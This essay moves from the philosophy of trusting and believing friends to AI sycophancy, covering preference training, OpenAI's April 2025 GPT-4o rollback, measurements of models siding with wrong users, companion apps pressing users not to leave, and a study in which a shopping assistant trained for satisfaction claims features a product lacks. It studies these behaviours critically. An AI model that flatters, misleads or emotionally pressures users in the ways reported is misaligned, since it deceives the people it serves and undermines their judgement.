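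Trust of this kind can influence only what hasn't happened yet. If you tell a friend, before she answers your question, that you will take her word, she may be more likely to answer honestly, but your trust can't change whether she did something wrong last week.

### A friend accused of theft

Suppose £500 disappears from a charity's cash box and someone accuses your friend. She tells you that she didn't take it and asks you to believe her. Acting as if she were innocent would give her only the benefit of the doubt, which is less than the belief she asked for.

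In a 2006 article on partiality in friendship, Sarah Stroud argued that good friends respond to accusations against each other differently than impartial observers would. They scrutinize the evidence more closely, look for innocent explanations and, if they have to accept the facts, interpret them more charitably, so they often reach different beliefs. Stroud concluded that friendship may require people to form beliefs in ways that standard theories of rational belief forbid, and she was willing to consider that those theories might be wrong.

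Simon Keller had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 with an example about praise. Rebecca is going to read her poems at a café, where the standard is usually low, and her friend Eric comes to listen. Keller thought a good friend would be more disposed to think well of her poems than a stranger with the same evidence. If he is right, it is normal for sincere praise between good friends to reveal more about the friendship than about the work.

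Evidentialists hold that people should believe only what their evidence supports. They can point out that friends usually have more evidence about a person than strangers do. Suppose you knew your friend well enough to put the chance that she would steal the money at only 1%, while a stranger would have put it at 10%. Two pieces of evidence then emerge, each 20 times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent.

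| What you both know | Chance of guilt, to a stranger | Chance of guilt, to you |
|---|---|---|
| She had access to the cash box | 10% | 1% |
| A witness saw her leave the room with an envelope | 69% | 17% |
| She also had a marked banknote from the box | 98% | 80% |

After the witness comes forward, the stranger thinks she probably did it and you think she probably didn't, and neither of you is being irrational. Much of what looks like loyalty may be this sort of knowledge. But the banknote changes your estimate too, and an evidentialist would say you should then stop believing she is innocent.

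Her denial is also evidence. If she would certainly deny it if innocent, and would deny it 80% of the time if guilty, the denial lowers the chance of guilt only from 80% to 76%. But if you know that she has always confessed to you in private, and that she would deny it to your face only 10% of the time if guilty, her denial to you lowers the chance to 29%. The friendship makes her word stronger evidence for you than for the police, so you can trust her more than they do without going against the evidence. Being her friend is not enough reason to assume this, because a guilty person may be most anxious to deceive the people whose respect she wants to keep.

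Evidentialists can accept much of what Stroud describes. It is reasonable to look harder for mistakes in the case against your friend, since an error would harm her and few others may bother to check. But if you have spent a week looking for innocent explanations and no time looking for incriminating ones, the explanations you have found will be skewed in her favor, and you should allow for that when deciding what to believe.

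They can also say that friendship governs what people do more than what they believe. You could find your friend a lawyer, refuse to gossip about her and listen to her side of the story, even if you thought she was probably guilty. This doesn't give her the belief she asked for, but if Hieronymi is right, no appeal to the friendship could, because the duties of friends don't bear on who took the money. Friends seem to owe each other a fair and patient hearing, and help that doesn't depend on the verdict. Belief that ignored the evidence would also be worth less to her, since you would have believed her just the same if she were guilty.

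### Wronging people by doubting or believing them

If your friend is innocent and you don't believe her, you have let her down in some way, even if you reasoned well. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1979 that not being believed is an insult and can be an injury. The hearer's reason for disbelieving also matters. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes what she calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against the speaker's social group. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man whom a white jury convicts of rape despite clear evidence that he is telling the truth. On her account, besides punishing him for a crime he didn't commit, the jurors wrong him as someone who can know things and tell others about them.

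Miranda Fricker distinguished testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credence, from innocent error. In one of her examples, a hearer disbelieves an honest man who is too shy to look her in the eye. Fricker thought the hearer could be blameless if she had good reason to treat his manner as a sign of insincerity. Research on lie detection weakens that excuse, since avoiding eye contact is a very poor sign of lying. A hearer who knows this and still holds it against a shy man bears some blame.

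Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. They imagine a man with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months. He comes home from a reception, where a guest spilled wine on his sleeve, and sees that his wife thinks he has been drinking. They suggest that we need more evidence to believe ill of someone when the belief risks wronging him. An evidentialist could object that this confuses the harm a belief does with the support for it. But the proposal has the practical advantage of letting you withhold judgement about your friend and the cash box without having to believe that she is innocent.

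Checking up on people carries its own risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more closely you monitor someone, the less you are trusting her. Sometimes people choose not to check, out of respect. Faulkner gives the example of leaving a diary on a desk where your partner will see it. Locking it away would protect your secrets, but you would never learn whether your partner would have read it, because even a snoop would leave a locked diary alone.

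In a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland, participants supervised two workers and monitored one more than the other. Both workers produced the same amount, but the supervisors later trusted the closely monitored worker less and kept watching him more. They seemed to think that worker had worked because they were watching. Monitoring can also make people behave worse. In an experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, one participant could either force another to hand over a minimum sum or leave her free to choose how much to give. Many people gave less when the minimum was imposed, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust.

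Credulity does harm too, often to people who had no say in it. If you wrongly believe your friend about the missing £500, the charity doesn't get its money back and suspicion may fall on another volunteer. You may also come to think that the honest witness was lying. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), William Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself into believing that his old ship is safe, then collects the insurance when it sinks with its passengers. Clifford held the man responsible for the deaths, even though his belief was sincere, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford also thought that credulous people encourage liars. Sperber makes a similar argument, that hearers' vigilance keeps speakers honest.

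When checking is necessary, people can make it less insulting by checking everyone routinely. If the charity has two people count the cash every evening, it isn't accusing either of them, and an honest volunteer has a record to point to if money goes missing.

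## How AI systems come to please and influence their users

You can only guess why a friend praised your essay, but you can partly trace how a language model came to praise it, because developers publish some of what they reward in training and outsiders can test the results. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with its user or praises them too much. A model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it, even though the word suggests a flatterer who wants something.

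### Training on people's preferences

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers usually train it to imitate good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) explains how the scores come from human preferences. People read two or more answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, a second program that predicts which answers people would like. The language model then answers many more requests, the preference model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

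Suppose a model writes four comments on a weak essay, and they score 8, 6, 5 and 5 out of 10. One method compares each score with the average of the group:

adjustment = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The average score is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the adjustment is +1.63 for the highest-scoring comment, 0 for the next and −0.82 for the other two. The highest-scoring comment may have received an 8 because it explained what was wrong with the essay, or because it was kind. The adjustment is the same either way, so if it scored well for being kind, the model becomes more likely to be kind about weak essays.

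Even a slight preference for praise among raters can make a model flatter much more often. Suppose half of a model's comments flatter the writer, half are frank, and they are otherwise equally good. If raters choose the flattering comment 55% of the time, a preference model trained on their choices learns to score flattery slightly higher. Developers might then have the language model write four comments and keep the one with the highest score. That comment will be flattering unless all four are frank, which happens one time in 16, so the share of flattering comments rises from 50% to 94%. Real answers also differ in accuracy and other qualities that raters care about, which can outweigh a small bonus for flattery.

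### What the ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for such a preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from a collection of ratings published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They had another model, GPT-4, compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

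probability that raters prefer answer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of the feature. Each α measures how much that feature matters, and σ converts the total into a probability. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

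Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. Some convincingly agreed with the mistake, and others explained why it was wrong. Paid raters usually chose the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so vanity is an unlikely reason for their mistakes. They could not look anything up, and probably couldn't tell which answer was true. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness, scoring the sycophantic answer above the explanation 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

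Training against that preference model made some kinds of sycophancy worse, but not all. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave increasingly biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one each time, the chosen answers repeated fewer of users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

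Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that a model should agree with a user who is right. They therefore separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three collections of ratings. In Anthropic's collection, paid workers played the part of users. In Chatbot Arena's, real users voted between two models' answers. Community Alignment's ratings came from people in five countries.

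| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between "more" and "less", in percentage points | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Same gap when the user made a correct factual claim | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
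| Same gap when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception. Its voters strongly favoured answers that sided with users who were wrong on moral questions. They were judging replies to their own messages, which may have made agreement more welcome.

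These results make it harder to blame sycophancy on a general human taste for flattery. They don't show that the ratings are harmless, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on them. Training can amplify a weak preference, and a model rewarded for agreeing with users when they are right may learn to agree with them in general.

Developers also use other models to rate answers, giving them written instructions about what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write such instructions for values like supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on 20 of these values. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions promoted a value, and 36.9% when they promoted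 its opposite. That gap was still growing when training stopped. However, the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows how well-meant instructions can teach a model to agree too much, but not how often they do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

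OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to 29 April. Three days later it published a longer, more specific account. OpenAI scores answers on several things, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

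OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction, and later said this was the wrong decision. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to find this fault, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to hold it back.

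### How common sycophancy is

The largest comparison with human advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026). They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts, of which 3,027 were requests for advice and 6,560 described potentially harmful actions, such as faking a former supervisor's signature. The other 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. For example, one person had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up commendable.

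For the Reddit posts, the models could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault. When they could answer freely, they endorsed the writer's behaviour slightly more often, at 56%. But a model that was lenient towards everyone would get similar results. To show that the models favoured the person asking, the researchers would also need to describe each quarrel from the other side.

Cheng and colleagues say that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Figures in an earlier version of the study with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), show that this means 49 percentage points. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what a user asking for advice had done, 39.1% of the human replies approved, compared with an average of 87.4% for the 11 models. The difference is 48 percentage points, but in relative terms the models approved more than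 twice as often. The 49 may be the average of the gaps for the three sets of prompts, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

The 48-point gap also leaves out replies that took no clear position, which made up between 57% and 86% of replies to requests for advice, depending on the model, and 69% of the human ones. If you count every reply, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and humans 12%. The models still approved about twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points. The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and advice columns, which may be blunter than what most people would hear from friends.

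One of the models, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, approved in 91% of its clear replies. The April 2025 update therefore seems to have exaggerated an existing tendency, which the rollback would not have removed.

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models, including the more recent Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved since 2025. But the lowest rates show that a model can be useful enough to sell and still rarely give in to its users in this way.

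The models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. They were therefore more likely to give in to the users who most needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect came from information about the user, not just from a longer prompt. The users were fictional, and real profiles may contain less detail, but the result fits OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

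### Training a model to be warm

A model can also become sycophantic by imitating a friendly style, without anyone rating its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and models and had the models' replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

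The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The difference was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that the capital of France was probably London, and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. The article's summary gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but the averages are a better guide to the typical effect.

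To check whether extra training of any kind might have damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They had apparently kept most of their abilities but used them less reliably in conversation.

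Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned to link warmth with softening the truth from human writing, where the two often go together, as in white lies. If they are right, a developer who only wants a model to sound friendly may also make it less honest, and could miss the change by relying on standard tests.

### By-products, product goals and sponsors

An AI system may flatter or steer its users because training happened to reward it, because the company wants people to keep using the product, or because somebody has paid for influence. The user may see much the same answer in each case, but different people are responsible.

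Flattery that is only a by-product of training doesn't reflect anyone's ulterior motive. The raters may have been trying to choose good answers, and the developers may have wanted accurate ones. The developer is still responsible for checking what its training has rewarded, and failing to check is careless even if it had no hidden aim.

That changes if a company discovers the flattery and keeps it because it is good for business. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic models and were more willing to use them again, and they argue that this gives developers little reason to fix the problem. OpenAI's rollback is some evidence that it was not willing to do anything to keep users. The evidence is not strong, because users were complaining widely and a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have done the same.

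Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, provide a clearer example of a possible commercial motive. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how six of these apps responded when users said goodbye. They had a GPT model play the user, chat until the app had replied four times, and then send a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some responses suggested that the user was leaving too soon, or that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

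A user's goodbye is revealing because she has made clear what she wants and the company may gain if she stays. But replies that press her to stay don't by themselves prove that the company planned them. The model could have learned from fiction that lovers protest when someone leaves. The company might have rewarded long conversations without choosing how the app should prolong them, or it might have told the app to keep people talking. Its instructions to the model and the scores it used in training would be much better evidence of its intentions than more examples of these replies.

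If the company did design or reward such replies to keep users online, it would have an ulterior motive in the full sense, whether or not the program wants anything. The user would see a companion who will miss her, while the company's reason would be commercial, and the tactic would work better if she didn't think about that reason.

When an AI system carries advertising, a sponsor may also have a motive. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the model said. The following month Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertising.

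The motive behind a labelled advertisement next to an answer is obvious, so it isn't ulterior. But if a shoe company paid a developer to have its model recommend the company's shoes in an answer that looked impartial, both the company and the developer would have a reason to hide the payment, and the user would mistake a sales pitch for advice.

Keeping advertisers away from the answers would prevent that, but the developer would still have its own reason to please users. A company that earns money from advertisements can show more of them to people who talk for longer. Subscriptions create a similar incentive, because customers who enjoy talking to a model are more likely to renew. However, a subscriber who gets what she needs in two minutes pays the same as one who stays for an hour, and costs less to serve.

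## Whether an AI system made to please can be sincere

When a language model calls your essay excellent, its praise can be sincere only if the model has an opinion of the essay that the praise matches. Many philosophers doubt that language models have opinions. Even if this one does, and also wishes you well in some way, you might discount its goodwill because a company trained it to please you. Resolving one of these doubts may not resolve the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

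### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

A parrot that squawks "excellent" is neither honest nor dishonest about your essay, because it isn't making a claim. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think that chatbots do make claims. People use chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's purpose. Chatbots also seem to switch between kinds of speech, since a false sentence is a fault in an answer to a factual question but not in a short story. And much like people who have made a claim, chatbots give reasons for what they said, answer challenges and withdraw the claim if you show that it is wrong.

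In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion and argue that current chatbots fail the second. The first is that the speaker's words must have the function of describing how things are, which may be true of a model that developers have trained to be correct. The second is that hearers must be able to sanction the speaker for getting things wrong. As Williams and Bayne explain it, this means that hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker responds to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's mistakes, and training on people's ratings makes the chatbot respond, in a way. But nothing is bad for a chatbot unless it is conscious or cares about something, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that today's chatbots meet either condition. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer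 that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading, but isn't punished by their reports.

Having something to lose makes people more careful about what they say, but a speaker may be able to say what she thinks without it. Someone who no longer cares what others think of her can still honestly tell you that your essay is dull. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that losing credibility would be bad for her even if she didn't care, because nobody would believe her when she needed help.

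Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots make "proto-assertions". When a toddler answers "zoo!" to a question about her day, she is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, although she may only half understand the word and has little idea of what other people know. A chatbot also has some features of a speaker and lacks others, though not the same ones as the toddler. The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, because you have, for example, either made a bet or you haven't. That seems right for bets, but children learn to make claims gradually, and it would be odd to insist that they began on a particular day. The category settles little, though, because if a chatbot's praise is only partly a claim, you still don't know whether it reflects any opinion.

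Others think chatbots don't even get this far. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) contrasts a model with a woman called Sita, who tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita thinks about the two places, forms a belief about the route and wants to pass it on. A model learns only to predict tokens (words or pieces of words), so if it has beliefs at all, they are about which tokens tend to occur together.

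However, a process can produce things it doesn't directly reward. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, but it has produced people with beliefs about trains. Similarly, a system might predict sentences about New York better if it represented where things in the city are, and Williams and Bayne cite research that found such correspondences inside models trained only on text. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look for meaning outside the human mind. They imagine a program that gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a credit score of 550. No single calculation inside the program means anything to her or to the bank. But the programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores matched those of human assessors, and with different training the same network might have predicted her favourite films. On a view like theirs, this history helps make 550 a judgement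 of her credit, even if nothing in the machine understands money.

A gentler way to deny that chatbots make claims is to say that their users are playing make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have a meaning within the make-believe, just as a cardboard box can be a fire engine, and that people can still learn about the world from them. If he is right, a chatbot's praise for your essay is sincere only in the way a character's praise in a play might be. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots as merely better props than calculators, when they have more of what it takes to be a speaker.

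In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that today's language models can't assert anything because they lack an attitude to the hearer that assertion requires. When people pass on knowledge by giving their word, they take the hearer's goal into account and try to get things right for her, which he calls a kind of respect. Respect within a shared activity calls for respect in return, since it would be unfair to take the benefit and give nothing back. But he argues that people don't owe the models any such respect, so the models can't be showing it.

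A defender might call the model's output "quasi-assertion" and point out that travellers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on respect, models can't make quasi-assertions, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a different way from human assertion. His argument is hard to fault as a description of good conversation, but he infers what a model lacks from what people owe it. If research showed that a model reliably weighed its user's goals, a critic could reason in the opposite direction and might conclude that people owed it some consideration.

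### Whether it has beliefs to match

Some philosophers accept that chatbots produce meaningful sentences but think these sentences are bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a distinction that Hicks and colleagues drew in 2024 between soft bullshit, which is merely indifferent to truth, and hard bullshit, which also misleads people about the speaker's aims. The argument that chatbots produce at least soft bullshit covers two cases. If a chatbot has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, they come from a design that aims at convincing text, in which truth is a by-product.

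How closely a chatbot's claims follow the truth seems to depend on what its developers reward, and they also reward correct answers. This argument overlooks that by treating indifference to truth as fixed by the kind of machine a chatbot is. Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Each model played a shopping assistant that either was told privately whether the cheapest of three products had a feature the customer wanted or was not given that information. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

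| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant might simply have become confused about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues also put the question to the models in multiple-choice form and treated the probability of each answer as the model's "internal belief". They concluded that the training had mostly left the models' grasp of the facts alone and loosened the connection between the facts and what the models claimed. They measure this looseness with a Bullshit Index:

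Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to statements and whether it claims they are true. Suppose a model puts the chance that an essay is good at 90% for five essays and at 10% for five others. If it praises the first five and criticises the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, r is −1 and the index is still 0, because lying consistently requires keeping track of the truth. If it praises four essays from each group, r is 0 and the index is 1. A flatterer that praised all ten would have no index, because a correlation can't be calculated when the claims don't vary.

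This experiment is the closest thing to evidence of how training a model to please affects its sincerity. But it used small, old models and training that rewarded little besides satisfaction, whereas the makers of commercial models reward several things at once. The "internal belief" is also just another answer the model gives when asked in a different way. A sceptic could say that the experiment found two conflicting habits rather than a belief that the model failed to report.

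Williams and Bayne describe work in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked inside models and found patterns of activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers urge caution about such results, though they regard it as an open question whether models have states that resemble beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's answers can be predicted by assuming that a single set of beliefs underlies them. This assumption predicted the answers of early models poorly and those of highly capable models well. The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

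Predicting how a model will behave may be enough to decide how to treat its praise. If a model gives your essay a low mark when you ask for a mark, advises a magazine to reject it, and calls it excellent when you say you wrote it, you have good reason to call the praise insincere in every sense that affects you, without having to decide whether the low mark expressed a belief.

To be sincere, a speaker also has to treat her words as answerable to her beliefs, and there is some evidence on whether models recognise this. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could easily be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because saying that it is raining implies that the speaker believes it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such sentences, using 200 statements and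 an imaginary speaker called Robin. Nearly all the models judged the sentences less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was only reading the statement from a worksheet before adding her own comment, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points if they reasoned first and 40 if they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary sentence.

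The models therefore seem to distinguish asserting from reciting. But Zheng and colleagues also put them in the speaker's place, with evidence that something was so and a belief that it wasn't. The models mostly followed their belief and denied that it was so. Yet as listeners, they judged that someone who uttered Moore's sentence might be in just that position. Their written reasoning suggests why, since some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases and applied what they remembered about his paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. That is a fair conclusion about how they judge Robin. We can infer less from it about their own honesty, because plenty of honest people have never heard of Moore and couldn't explain what is wrong with his sentence.

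### When sincerity isn't enough

If nobody can agree on whether a model has beliefs, it may be better to require truthfulness than honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it (almost) always states only what is true. You can check truthfulness against the facts without finding out what the system believes, which you would have to do to check honesty. The paper also defines an AI lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no regard for truth. The shopping assistant's claims come close to fitting this definition, whether or not it believed them.

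Their main worry about asking only for honesty is "strategic delusion". Suppose a developer rewards a model for praise and penalises it whenever its praise doesn't match its beliefs. The model could satisfy both demands by coming to believe that weak essays are good. Its praise would then be sincere, but no more useful to you than praise from a friend who has talked herself into liking your essay because she likes you.

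Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system of its time should have been able to recognise as such. This standard works well for a claim that a phone has a certain feature, but less well for a claim that an essay is moving, because people disagree about what would make that true and much of what the listener wants to know is whether the speaker is sincere. A rule that forbids only falsehoods also lets a model mislead with true statements, for example by praising an essay's one good paragraph and saying nothing about the rest.

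### Whether goodwill survives being built in

Suppose a future model believed its praise and wanted you to write well. Its developer would still have had a reason to give it that wish, and people are often suspicious of kindness that serves someone else's purpose.

A courtier who charms the king to get ahead, and loses interest when the king loses his throne, had an ulterior motive. A paid carer also has something to gain, but her wage may explain only why she comes to work, not why she stays late to hear the end of a story. A woman whose parents praised her whenever she gave way may have grown up to like pleasing people. She no longer seeks her parents' praise and may mean every kind word, though she will probably be slow to tell you that your essay is dull. Parents' love for their children exists largely because ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, but a father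 who gets up at three in the morning to comfort a baby is thinking about the baby rather than his genes.

The courtier aims at his reward, but the father doesn't aim at the useful effect that explains why fathers love their children. You can't tell which of these people a model resembles just from knowing that training rewarded its praise. It might praise you to win approval, as the courtier would. It might have acquired a real wish for you to do well, or just a habit of agreeing, like the woman whose parents rewarded her for giving way.

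Unlike evolution, a company shapes an AI system for a purpose. Philosophers who write about free will have studied what difference this makes. In an example from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a dean wants a philosopher, Beth, to work as hard as her colleague Ann. He hires brainwashers, who give Beth values like Ann's without her knowledge. Beth now wants to work all day and, when she thinks about it, approves of wanting to. Mele holds that she is less autonomous than Ann, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to shape her own values.

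Derk Pereboom imagines four versions of a story in which a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing makes him selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. In every version, Plum acts on his own desires and can reflect on them. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him, and that no difference between one version and the next is big enough to make him responsible. Michael McKenna disagrees and argues in the opposite direction that if the ordinary Plum may be responsible, the programmed one may be too.

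Neither example shows that the person is insincere. If Beth says that she loves her work, she is telling the truth about herself, and Plum really did want what he killed for. Manipulation instead casts doubt on whether a person deserves credit or blame for her attitudes. If you learned that scientists had given your friend her fondness for you, you might wonder whether she deserved your thanks, but you couldn't accuse her of pretending. Beth's case is also worse than a model's in one respect, because the brainwashers replaced values she already had. Ernie, another of Mele's characters, is a closer match. A goddess creates him as a single cell because she knows that he will perform a certain act 30 years later. He had no earlier values to replace, and if the act is kind, he can still do it out of sincere kindness.

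The comparison with Plum should worry a user in one respect, because it matters whether a model's makers can still change it. A company can retrain a model or change its standing instructions at any time, so it is more like the neuroscientists who keep adjusting Plum than like the goddess. If the company revised the model's attitudes whenever more warmth would sell more subscriptions, the model might be sincere at every moment, but the company's motives would still be a better guide to next month's advice than the model's.

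A related debate is whether it is wrong to create beings designed to serve. Steve Petersen has argued that it could be permissible to create artificial people who want to do our chores, since a desire that comes from a designer is no less the servant's own than one that comes from evolution. Mark Walker compared robot nannies to humans engineered to be content as nannies, and thought that if making the humans is wrong, so is making robots of equal moral standing. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza hold that people who create AI systems deserving as much moral consideration as humans should give those systems enough self-respect to value their own interests, and enough freedom to explore other values and perhaps reject their original ones.

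This debate is mainly about whether the designer wrongs the servant. A servant wronged in this way could be entirely sincere in wanting to serve, which is part of what makes the case disturbing. But Schwitzgebel and Garza's demand for freedom also matters for users, because approval from a system that can only approve is no sign that the user has done anything well.

### Origins, present aims and unwelcome truths

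Being built in does not by itself make goodwill insincere. If it did, parental love and most good manners would be insincere too. But warmth from a model trained to be warm to everybody is as weak a sign of your essay's quality as praise from a reader who praises everything. Knowing where the warmth comes from should make you less confident in the praise without convincing you that it is false.

Another answer is that only the system's present aims matter. This best fits the definition of sincerity, which doesn't mention where a belief or feeling came from, and it also explains what is wrong with the courtier. But it is nearly useless as practical advice, because a system that aims for you to do well and one that aims for your approval will give the same answer whenever the truth is pleasant. Even a benevolent aim may not protect you, since a system that aimed to make you happy this evening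 might call a bad essay good, as people do when they tell white lies.

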